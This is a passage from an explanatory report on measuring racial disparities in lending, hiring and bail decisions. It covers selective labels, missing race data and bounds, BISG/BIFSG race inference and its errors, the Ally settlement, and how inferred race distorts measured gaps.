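A real lender could not calculate these error rates from its own records. It would know that 660 of its 800 White borrowers had repaid, but not how many of the 200 White applicants it refused would have. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the lender made no mistaken refusals. If all of them would have repaid, it mistakenly refused 23% of creditworthy White applicants and 47% of creditworthy Black ones. Since the share who would have repaid could differ by group, the records are compatible with any gap from 23 points against White applicants to 47 points against Black applicants.

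*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore treats a model's errors and disparities as quantities that the data can only bound. Selection rates avoid the problem because they do not depend on what happens after the decision, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. The problem remains in risk-adjusted regression. Jung and colleagues could estimate the risk of carrying a weapon only from people whom officers had frisked, and had to assume that the estimates also applied to people who were not frisked. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests on approved loan applicants have systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair a model is for all applicants.

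New York City's bail courts offer a way around the problem, because the city assigns defendants to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and the behavior of those released by a judge who releases nearly everyone shows how nearly all defendants would behave. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used 595,186 cases and 268 judges to estimate that 35% of White and 44% of Black defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge released every defendant.

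The researchers then trained a model to recommend whom to release, without using race as an input. The model's release rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for White defendants, and 7.9 points of that gap remained between defendants who would behave the same way if released. An estimate based only on defendants whom judges had actually released was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels caused little distortion here. But the judges had released 73% of defendants, and the distortion could be much greater for an employer that hires 3% of its applicants. A lender could collect the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff and recording who repays.

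Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied the same approach to the judges' own decisions. Release rates differed by 6.8 percentage points overall and by 4.2 points between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Controlling for criminal history and type of crime would have hidden 0.7 of those 4.2 points.

These results depend on what "equally qualified" means. Jung and colleagues compare people who appear equally risky on the available information, while Arnold and colleagues compare people who would behave the same way. The hypothetical lender applies a single cutoff, so it has no disparity by the first definition. By the second, about 16 points of its 20-point gap in approval rates remain, because Black applicants who would repay are more likely to look like poor risks. Auditors who report an adjusted gap should state which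 definition they used.

### Should the raw gap or the adjusted gap count?

The best argument for counting the raw gap is that qualifications can be the product of discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of biased policing, which leaves Black applicants with more criminal records than equally qualified White applicants. An employer that applies the same rule about records to everyone then passes the bias on. The published version (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) reports a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for these workers to get the experience that later employers rewarded.

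Adjusting for merit does not fully answer this argument. If experience makes people better at the job, people whom earlier employers shut out will be less productive, and an auditor who adjusts for merit will treat the resulting gap as justified.

The best argument for the adjusted gap is that an audit should measure how much the audited decision adds to the disparity. A lender did not create its applicants' debts, and Bhutta and colleagues found that observable risk explains most of the gap in mortgage denials. Equal approval rates could also harm the people they are meant to help. To raise its Black approval rate from 60% to 80%, the hypothetical lender would have to make 200 loans to people with a 40% chance of repaying, and 120 of those loans would default.

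Arnold and colleagues also argue on legal grounds that the right comparison is between people with the same potential for a measurable outcome, such as productivity or profit. They read *Griggs* and guidance from banking regulators as requiring a legitimate justification to rest on such an outcome. They acknowledge that differences in risk may result from discrimination in policing, housing or employment, but hold those differences fixed to isolate the effect of the bail decision.

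Under Title VII, the raw gap can be evidence at the first step of a case and the adjusted gap at the second. An auditor who publishes only the adjusted gap accepts the employer's justification before anyone has tested it. Even a gap that merit fully explains can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

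## What to do when race is not recorded

The calculations so far use each person's race, but many logs lack it or contain it for only some people. How much an auditor can still learn depends on how many people have no recorded race and why.

### Why race is missing

In lending, race goes unrecorded mainly because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about it. The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, because a lender cannot act directly on something it does not know, but it also deprives the lender's auditors of the data they need. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* lists the exceptions. A lender must ask when the applicant's home secures the loan, so mortgages have much better data than car loans or credit cards. For other loans, a lender may ask as part of a self-test, a check of its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.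 It must then tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not hold an answer or a refusal against them.

Small-business lending is a partial exception. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data on small-business loan applications. CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking* records that the bureau issued a revised rule on 1 May 2026, and lenders must start collecting on 1 January 2028, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Lenders must have procedures designed to obtain answers, but the bureau will no longer automatically treat a low response rate as evidence that a lender discouraged applicants from answering.

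Employers may ask about race, but some choose not to, and applicants can decline to answer. In the Pymetrics study, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues explain that each employer decided whether Pymetrics could collect demographic data, and that some employers may already have collected it themselves. Active refusal may therefore explain only a small part of the missing data. Gender was missing for 52% of applicants, and only 0.17% chose "prefer not to say", although people can also refuse by leaving a question blank.

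The researchers had no names from which to infer race. The missing data very likely made their count of positions with adverse impact too low. Their estimate of the share of such positions could be too high or too low, because employers that blocked data collection may have had larger or smaller gaps than other employers.

### The end of yearly workforce reports

American employers are also losing a federal reason to record race. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to file a yearly form, the EEO-1, that counts their workers by race, sex and broad job category. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It finalized the decision by another 2–1 vote on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report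 workers' race* (2026).

In its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 23 July, the commission argues that the reports may push employers to discriminate in order to even out their numbers, and that compelling every large employer to classify its workers by race may be unconstitutional. Its investigators could still request records when examining a particular complaint. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, replied that discrimination would become harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, told NPR that the reports helped staff decide quickly which employers to look at.

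The forms counted employees, not applicants, so they never gave auditors selection rates. Losing them would matter more indirectly, because the proposal would also end the duty to keep the records behind the reports, and an investigator can obtain only the records that an employer has kept. In June, the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) advised companies to keep inviting applicants to state their race, because the 1978 guidelines separately require larger employers to keep selection data for each job. That reason will no longer hold if the EEOC also ends the guidelines' record-keeping duty, as it plans to.

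### When missing data distort a gap

Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* if the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the person. The people who state their race are then a random sample of everyone, and the auditor loses only precision. Data are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the log records. For example, if applicants for office jobs answer more often than applicants for warehouse jobs, the auditor can compare groups within each type of job. The difficult case is data *missing not at random*, where the chance depends on race itself or on something else the log lacks.

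When some applicants don't state their race, the error in the impact ratio depends on which applicants those are. In the running example, the model passes 600 of 2,000 White applicants and 210 of 1,000 Black applicants, for a true impact ratio of 0.70. The table shows what an auditor would calculate using only the applicants who stated their race.

| Who states their race | White rate | Black rate | Black rate / White rate |
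|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everyone | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 60% of White and 30% of Black applicants | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 80% of those passed and 40% of those rejected | 46% | 35% | 0.75 |
| Half of White applicants, 80% of Black applicants passed and 40% of Black applicants rejected | 30% | 35% | 1.16 |

In the second row, Black applicants answer half as often as White applicants, yet the ratio is still correct. Different response rates do not bias selection rates as long as, within each group, people who answered were as likely to be selected as people who did not. The lower response rate among Black applicants would, however, make the auditor underestimate their number.

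The third row could arise if the employer asked again at the interview, after the rejected applicants had gone. Both selection rates are far too high, and their ratio moves towards 1. The odds ratio is still correct, at 0.62, because the response rates multiply both groups' odds of selection by the same factor. In the last row, the outcome affects the response rate of only one group, and a model that disadvantages Black applicants appears to favour them.

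An auditor can check for part of this problem without knowing anyone's race, by comparing the selection rates of people who reported their race and people who did not. Audits under Local Law 144 must already report the number of people whose race is unknown. Adding their selection rate would take little extra work and would reveal the pattern in the third row.

### Bounds for the missing answers

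When the auditor does not know why some people did not report their race, the safest approach is to calculate *bounds*, the smallest and largest disparities consistent with the data.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that they are Black | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Stated that they are White | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Did not state their race | 600 | 300 | 50% |

Among the people who answered, the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold. Suppose the auditor knows that 100 of the other 600 are Black and the rest are White, but not which ones. If the model selected x of those 100, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is

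R = [ (50 + x)/200 ] / [ (480 − x)/800 ]

If the model rejected all 100, x is 0, the rates are 25% and 60%, and the ratio is 0.42. If it selected all 100, the rates are 75% and 47.5%, and the ratio is 1.58. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for Black applicants to a large advantage. The ratio is below 0.8 if x is 38 or less, and Black applicants have the higher rate if x is more than 56.

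Using only the 400 answers means assuming that people who did not answer had the same selection rates as people of their race who did. The log makes this doubtful. At those rates, the model would have selected about 350 of the 600 people who did not answer, but it selected 300. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 100 times.

The bounds become even wider if the auditor does not know how many of the 600 are Black. The ratio could then range from 0.16, if 300 are Black and the model rejected all of them, to 2.92, if 300 are Black and it selected all of them. The auditor can estimate a plausible number from local population figures, but the racial makeup of the applicants may differ from that of the local population.

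Unlike a confidence interval, the bounds do not narrow as the sample grows. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, a confidence interval would shrink by about two-thirds, but the bounds would stay at 0.42 and 1.58. Only a higher response rate or further assumptions can narrow them. If 60 people had not answered instead of 600, with the same overall mix of races and the same selection rates as in the table, the bounds would be 0.79 and 0.89. If the auditor instead assumes that the Black and White selection rates among the 600 differ by at most ten percentage points in either direction, the bounds are 0.84 and 1.03. Readers who doubt that assumption can compare these bounds with the original ones to see how much it affects the conclusion.

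### Missing labels and ordinary variation

Missing race data can also affect the choice of a remedy, because many techniques for reducing a disparity use race labels to train or adjust the model. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often missing labels changed which technique an audit recommended. The experiment used census survey data in which everyone's race and sex were known. It covered four prediction tasks, such as predicting income, and five candidate methods, including ordinary training with no correction. The audit recommended one method using a fixed rule about fairness and accuracy.

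Tomar then hid labels and ran the audit again. In some runs, labels were hidden at random, leaving 0% to 80% of them. In others, one majority group kept its labels four times as often as everyone else. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons.

That figure is less alarming when compared with the baseline. When Tomar repeated the audit with every label present and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, the recommendation still changed 53.8% of the time. Only the setting with no labels at all exceeded its baseline, at 60.2%, and this was an artefact. Without labels, two of the corrective methods produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and an alphabetical tie-break decided which name to report. Treating identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

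The baseline was an imperfect measure of pure chance because each new seed also drew a different sample of the data, whereas the runs with hidden labels used the same rows as the originals. With the sample held fixed, the baseline would be lower, and some effects of missing labels might exceed it. A recommendation that changes in more than half of reruns is also worrying in itself, because it means the audit could barely distinguish between the candidate methods.

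More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that used them and kept the full set for measuring their results. The experiment therefore does not show how far missing labels distort a measured disparity, which is the usual problem in an audit of logged decisions. In the bounding example, the applicants' ratio could still be anywhere between 0.42 and 1.58, however stable the recommendations were.

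The proposed remedy is a list of nine disclosures, including the share of labels available, whether the loss of labels depended on group, and how much the results change in a rerun with complete labels. An auditor who has never had complete labels cannot report the last of these, but can still rerun the analysis with different seeds on the available labels.

### Ways to obtain race data

An auditor who finds the bounds too wide has several options, which differ mainly in who has to handle the data.

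| Option | Cost | Privacy risk | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | Low, but mostly useful for future decisions | Decision-makers may see the answers | Refusals |
| Survey a sample | Moderate, because people need several reminders | A new file of names and races, though a small one | Sampling error and refusals |
| Link to another dataset through a trusted third party | High, because of legal agreements and matching | Names and outcomes leave the company | Unmatched people and wrong matches |
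| Infer race | Low | People receive a racial label they did not choose | Wrong labels, which may be related to the outcome |
| Report bounds | Very low | None beyond the existing log | A range that may be too wide for a verdict |

Asking applicants their race is the best option where the law allows it. If they answer before the decision, their answers can't be a reaction to it. Refusal may be related to qualifications or to distrust of the employer, so the auditor should still report bounds for the people who decline. DirectEmployers recommends storing the answers apart from the applications and keeping them out of hiring decisions. Auditors should also check how race was recorded in older data, because it may not be self-reported. Until late 2005, the EEOC preferred that employers fill in the EEO-1 by judging each worker's race by sight, according to the Federal Register.

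A survey can make an audit of past decisions useful at modest cost. In the bounding example, suppose the auditor contacts a random 150 of the 300 selected people whose race is unknown, and a random 150 of the 300 rejected ones. If everyone answers, and 20 of the selected and 30 of the rejected are Black, the auditor can estimate that the 600 include 40 selected and 60 rejected Black applicants. The estimated ratio is 0.82, with a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.92. This range is much narrower than the original bounds of 0.16 and 2.92, but it still does not settle whether the ratio is below 0.8. The estimate also assumes that everyone answers. People who have just been rejected may ignore the survey, and each one who does brings back some of the original uncertainty. Following up persistently with 300 people is therefore better than sending one email to all 600.

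Linking suits organisations whose applicants already appear in a dataset that includes race, such as a government agency's records. The organisation sends names and outcomes to a third party, the agency sends names and races, and the third party matches them and returns only the counts for each group. Neither side sees the other's information about individuals. The third party temporarily holds both sets of data, so the agreement should require it to delete them. The agreement should also set a minimum group size, because very small groups in the returned table can identify people. Wrong matches usually make groups look more alike. In the running example, if 100 randomly chosen Black applicants were recorded as White and 100 randomly chosen White applicants as Black, the measured ratio would rise from 0.70 to about 0.74. People who have moved or changed their names are harder to match, so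 the auditor should check whether the model selected them at a different rate.

Inferring race from names and addresses requires no contact with applicants and can cover every past decision, so it appeals to lenders that are not allowed to ask about race and to auditors who arrive years later. But it also introduces errors that are harder to notice than missing data, because a log filled with inferred labels looks complete. An auditor who can survey even a few hundred people should use some of their answers to check the labels.

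## Inferring race from names and addresses

In the United States, the usual way to infer race is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on places. Surnames are often a strong predictor of whether someone is Hispanic or Asian, but a weaker predictor of whether someone is Black, because Black and White Americans share many surnames. Addresses help more in distinguishing these two groups, because many neighbourhoods are segregated. BISG gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group, which an auditor can use directly or convert into a single label.

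### From a surname and an area to a probability

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. An applicant with this surname lives in an area that contains 0.003% of the country's Black population and 0.001% of its White population. A Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live there, so the probability that the applicant is Black is

0.40 × 3 / (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.67

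The address has raised the probability from 40% to 67%. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which in general gives

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race, surname) / P(area | surname)

The census does not publish the second term on the right, which for a Black applicant named Smith would be the share of Black Smiths who live in the applicant's area. BISG replaces it with P(area | race), the share of all Black people who live there. The denominator only rescales the results so the probabilities for all groups add up to one.

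CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) gives the example of a person named Smith in California. Nationally, 22.2% of Smiths are Black and 1.6% are Hispanic. California is home to 6% of the country's Black adults, 8% of its White adults and 28% of its Hispanic adults. Knowing that this Smith lives in California therefore lowers the probability that they are Black to 16.6% and raises the probability that they are Hispanic to 5.4%.

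Multiplying by the area's own racial makeup instead is an easy mistake. By the census counts in the same paper, the area in the first example would have about 820 Black adults and 1,570 White ones, making it about 34% Black. Multiplying the surname percentages by 34% and 66% would give the applicant only a 26% probability of being Black. This counts the smaller size of the Black population twice, because the surname percentages already reflect it.

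### When surname and place are not independent

BISG's substitution is valid only if surname and place are independent given race, meaning that Black people named Smith are spread across the country the same way as other Black people. The assumption is never exactly true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points out.

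BISG fails more seriously when a racial category combines groups that have different surnames and live in different places. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the example of the Asian category, which includes Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans. The surname Lee is common among Chinese, Korean, White and Black Americans. In a Vietnamese neighbourhood, BISG would raise the probability that a person named Lee is Asian, although few Asian residents there are likely to have that name.

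An extension called BIFSG (Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding) also uses first names. It multiplies each group's weight by the share of that group with the applicant's first name. If the applicant in the first example has a first name that is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the probability of being Black rises from 67% to 80%. BIFSG assumes that, within each racial group, first names are independent of both surname and place. This is doubtful for Asian Americans in particular, because a first name and a surname may both indicate the same country of origin, in which case BIFSG counts the same evidence twice.

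### Old tables and missing names

The census surname tables cover only names shared by at least 100 people. The Census Bureau released the 2020 tables in April 2026. They include about 156,600 surnames and, for the first time, the racial makeup of about 53,600 first names. Before then, researchers who wanted to use first names needed other sources, such as voter files.

Older tables can mislead because the population changes. The CFPB's 2014 method combined surname data from the 2000 census with area data from the 2010 census. According to the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the top 1,000 between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. An auditor who compares disparities from different years should use the same tables throughout, or a change in the tables may look like a change in the model.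 The Census Bureau also added noise to the 2020 counts to protect confidentiality, and the noise matters most for rare names.

About 10% of Americans have a surname that is not in the tables. The CFPB excluded these people, as well as anyone whose address it could not place within at least a five-digit zip code. In a test on 216,798 mortgage applications, these exclusions removed 12% of the sample, almost entirely because of unmatched surnames.

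Other versions of BISG keep people with unlisted surnames and rely on their address alone. This works poorly, and unlisted surnames are more common in some racial groups than others. Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. For Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did barely better than guessing from the group's overall share.

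The researchers therefore trained a model to estimate race from a person's full name, using data on voters in four other Southern states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the model reduced the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points.

### What "accurate" means

Inferred probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual proportions. For example, 70% of the people given a 70% probability of being Black should be Black. The CFPB's test used mortgage data, and mortgage lenders record race, so the inferred probabilities can be checked against the recorded race.

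| Inferred probability of being Black | Applicants | Black, according to BISG | Black, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 4,916 | 25% | 18% |
| 50% to 60% | 1,680 | 55% | 44% |
| 80% to 90% | 1,517 | 85% | 81% |
| 90% to 100% | 3,693 | 96% | 92% |

The probabilities are too high in every row. Across all 190,435 applicants in the final sample, they add up to 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who reported being Black. CFPB says the likely reason is that the census describes residents, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately White. Dasanaike and Imai found that the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for voters, but an auditor cannot assume the same of a particular lender's customers.

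Once an auditor gives each person a single label, *precision* and *recall* also matter. Precision is the share of people with a given label who belong to that group, and recall is the share of a group's members who receive its label. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* compares self-reported race with BIFSG labels for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, each labelled with the most probable group. Its counts give the following results.

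| Group | Voters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 86.1% | 91.0% |
| Black | 433,825 | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Other | 54,639 | 20.0% | 13.4% |

BIFSG correctly labelled 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% of them White. The 74% that the study reports under the heading "accuracy" is precision, the share of voters labelled Black who are Black, but the heading makes it easy to misread as the share of Black voters labelled correctly. Overall, 81% of the labels are correct, compared with 67% if every voter were labelled White.

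Precision also depends on the racial makeup of the data. BIFSG labelled 6.6% of White voters as Black. If a lender had 950 White and 50 Black applicants and the error rates stayed the same, BIFSG would correctly label about 32 Black applicants and wrongly label about 63 White applicants as Black, so only about a third of the people labelled Black would be Black. The error rates would also change with where the applicants lived, so an auditor cannot just apply the North Carolina rates.

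Some auditors assign a person to a group only when the probability for that group reaches a cutoff such as 80%. In the CFPB's mortgage data, this would raise precision for Black applicants to 89%, but recall would be only 39%. The auditor would count 5,210 Black applicants, less than half the true number, whereas summing the same probabilities gives an overestimate.

Labelling each person with their most probable racial group also distorts the totals. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that such labels overstated the White share of voters in Florida's voter file by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

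### Groups that the method serves worst

BISG is nearly useless for identifying Native Americans and people of more than one race. CFPB's mortgage sample included 248 American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. BISG gave 21 people a probability above 50% of belonging to this group, and only three of the 21 actually did. Of the 741 multiracial applicants, BISG gave three a probability above 50% of being multiracial. Auditors who rely on BISG therefore can't learn much about how a model treats either group, however many decisions they examine.

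Black people in mostly White areas are also easy to miss. In CFPB's data, the correlation between inferred and reported race for Black applicants was 0.40 using surnames alone and 0.58 using addresses alone. For Asian applicants, the figures were 0.81 and 0.38. Because BISG relies heavily on address to identify Black applicants, those it classifies as Black tend to live in different places from those it misses. This can distort a measured gap if the audited model's decisions also vary by place.

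Imputing race from surnames can also misclassify women who take a husband's surname. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested BIFSG on voters in six Southern states. It correctly labelled 55% of Asian women and 65% of Asian men, and 79% of Hispanic women and 86% of Hispanic men. Among Asian voters, the gap between the sexes shrank by about half when Dasanaike excluded women who shared a surname with a partner of another race.

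North Carolina's records also contain voters' earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, BIFSG correctly labelled 11% using the current surname and 51% using the earlier one. For Asian women, the share rose from 14% to 40%. An employer or lender that records former names could do the same. Without earlier surnames, an audit that combines race and sex, as New York City's hiring law requires, would be less reliable for Asian and Hispanic women than for men in the same groups.

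### The Ally case

BISG came from health research. Elliott and colleagues published it in 2009 and tested it on health plan members whose race was known. It was more accurate than surnames or addresses alone. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) found that it predicted race better than the other methods tested on mortgage data.

CFPB adopted the method to examine loans for which lenders may not ask about race. Its best-known case concerned Ally, a large car lender that set an interest rate based on the borrower's credit risk, let dealers charge more, and shared the extra revenue with them. In December 2013, CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties after concluding that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar White borrowers.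 Ally settled without admitting the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013).

Critics attacked the accuracy of the inferred race data. The car dealers' association NADA cited an industry-funded 2014 study that found the CFPB's method overestimated the number of African Americans by 41%. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, cited internal CFPB documents to argue that the method could identify only about 19 of every 100 African American applicants.

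Both problems can occur in the same data. In CFPB's mortgage sample, adding up the probabilities overestimates the number of Black applicants, while using an 80% cutoff misses most of them. The overcount is more relevant to CFPB's analysis, which used the probabilities directly, and the difficulty of identifying individuals matters when each applicant is given a racial label. Neither figure alone is enough to determine whether the estimated gap in markups was too large or too small.

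The critics also argued that the CFPB had not controlled for legitimate reasons for a lower markup, such as a dealer's need to match a competing offer. This objection would have remained even if the CFPB had known every borrower's race.

Probabilities can support an estimate of the total harm to a group even if they are wrong about many individuals, but paying the borrowers required labeling each one. A high cutoff would exclude most eligible borrowers, while a lower one would result in more payments to ineligible people. In January 2016, the committee's chairman called for a halt to payments until someone had verified that the recipients were eligible, according to Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB’s Auto-Lending Policies* (2016).

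Similar cases against other car lenders followed until 2016. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's bulletin on car lending but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unchanged.

### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

State insurance regulators have since turned to inferred race. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to test whether their use of outside consumer data, or of models that rely on it, discriminates unfairly. In September 2023, the state's insurance division drafted a yearly test for life insurers, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* still described it as a draft in 2026. An insurer would infer each applicant's race with BIFSG, then regress approvals and premiums on race, controlling for policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and exceeded a set size, the insurer would have to find out which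 data contributed to it.

Fixing the controls in advance guards against discrimination-hacking. In June 2024 the life insurers' association proposed a more flexible test that would also control for the model's output. Controlling for the output would largely defeat the purpose of the audit, because included-variable bias could hide a disparity that the model produced.

In Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, New York's insurance regulator encourages insurers to assess whether their underwriting and pricing affect protected groups disproportionately, but does not expect them to collect race data for this purpose. They may use the data they have or infer race with "accepted statistical methodologies". Because the letter does not prescribe a method, two insurers with the same customers and prices could report different gaps if one assigned each customer a race label and the other used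 race probabilities.

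## How inferred race distorts the measured gap

Auditors can estimate a gap from inferred race in two ways. The *threshold estimator* gives each person a single label, either the most probable group or a group whose probability exceeds a cutoff, and then compares selection rates as if people had reported those labels. The *weighted estimator* counts each person towards every group in proportion to the probabilities, so an applicant with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of a White one. Both estimates can be far from the true gap, and on the same data one can overstate it while the other understates it.

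### Random mislabelling

Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor's labels are imperfect. Of the people labelled Black, 26% are White, and of the people labelled White, 10% are Black, which is roughly the error found among North Carolina voters. If the wrong labels have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the measured approval rates are

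Labelled Black: 0.74 × 60% + 0.26 × 80% = 65.2%

Labelled White: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 60% = 78.0%

The measured ratio is 0.84, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. The measured gap is 12.8 points, which is the true gap of 20 points multiplied by 1 − 0.26 − 0.10. Random errors always shrink a gap this way, unless the labels are no better than guesses.

How much the measured gap shrinks depends on the share of applicants who are Black. In the earlier example of a lender with 50 Black applicants in 1,000, only about a third of the people labelled Black were Black. With the approval rates used here, that lender's measured rates would be about 73% and 80%, a ratio of 0.92. Two lenders that treat applicants identically can therefore get different results, and the one with a smaller share of Black applicants will look fairer.

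A larger sample does not correct this distortion. With 10,000 people under each label, the 95% confidence interval for the first lender's gap would run from 11.6 to 14.0 points, which is narrow but well below the true gap of 20 points.

### Why weighting can hide a gap

The weighted estimator avoids labels, but it has a bias of its own even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Let G be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, let Y be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let p be the probability of being Black given the applicant's name and place. The two rates to compare are

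True Black approval rate = average of G × Y / average of G

Weighted estimate = average of p × Y / average of p

Calibration makes the denominators equal, so any error comes from the numerators. Among people who share a name and a place, p is the same for everyone, and the average of p × Y is simply p times their approval rate. The average of G × Y differs from this by the covariance of G and Y, which is negative if the Black people among them get fewer approvals. Averaging over all names and places gives

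estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance of G and Y among people with the same name and place) / (Black share of applicants)

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that if Black applicants do worse than White applicants with the same name and place, the estimated Black rate is too high. By the same argument, the estimated White rate is too low, so the gap looks smaller than it is.

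In an extreme case, the measured gap vanishes. Suppose every applicant has a 50% probability of being Black, half of them really are, and the lender approves 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the estimated Black approval rate is too high by 0.05 / 0.5, or ten percentage points. The estimated Black and White rates are both 50%, the overall approval rate, because each applicant counts half towards each group.

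A decision is itself evidence about race, and the weighted estimator ignores this evidence. In this example, 60% of the approved applicants are White and 60% of the refused ones are Black, but the estimator treats every applicant as half White and half Black. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) found that refusals were strongly correlated with being Black in mortgage data on 1.46 million people in five eastern states. Their race probabilities were based only on the census tract, a small area used for census statistics. The weighted estimates of approval rates were least accurate for Black and Hispanic applicants.

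The weighted estimator misses more of the gap when names and places predict race poorly. If Black applicants trail White applicants with the same name and place by a constant amount, the formula implies that the estimator captures only a fraction r² of that amount, where r is the correlation between the inferred probability and actual race. With a correlation of 0.7, it captures about half. It fully captures any part of the gap that arises because the groups live in different places.

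The weighted estimator is therefore accurate when people with the same name and place have the same chance of approval whatever their race. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds if the model's decision depends only on information also used to infer race. It would hold for a model that set prices by postcode alone, but usually not for one that also used income or credit history, because neighbours of different races often differ in both.

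### Why labels can enlarge a gap

Inferred race labels can exaggerate a gap because their errors are rarely random. If heavily Black areas are also poorer, the Black applicants correctly identified by an address-based method will tend to have lower incomes than those it misses.

In a simple example of the effect, the richer of two neighbourhoods has 70 White and 30 Black applicants, and the poorer one has 30 White and 70 Black applicants. An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood White and everyone in the poorer one Black. The first two rows of the table are examples from Chen and colleagues, with the weighted estimates added.

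| Approved in richer area (White, Black) | Approved in poorer area (White, Black) | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 80%, 60% | 50%, 30% | 32 points | 38 points | 15 points |
| 80%, 60% | 80%, 60% | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

In the first row, the lender looks only at the neighbourhood. Labelling counts 30 successful Black applicants as White and 30 unsuccessful White applicants as Black, which raises the gap from 40 points to 100. The weighted estimate is exactly right because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race. In the second row, Black applicants are approved more often than their White neighbours, and both methods exaggerate the gap. The last row has no difference between neighbourhoods,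 so the labelling errors are unrelated to approval and both methods understate the gap. The third row, probably the most realistic case, has differences both between neighbourhoods and between neighbours, and the two methods err in opposite directions.

Chen and colleagues split the threshold estimator's error into three terms, which simplify to

estimated rate − true rate = e × (w − c) − m × (x − c)

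For the Black approval rate, c is the approval rate of Black applicants labelled correctly, w that of people wrongly labelled Black, and x that of Black applicants the method missed. The weights are e, the share of people labelled Black who are not (one minus precision), and m, the share of Black applicants missed (one minus recall). People wrongly labelled Black usually raise the estimate, because most are White. Missing Black applicants lowers it if those applicants live in richer areas and are approved more often.

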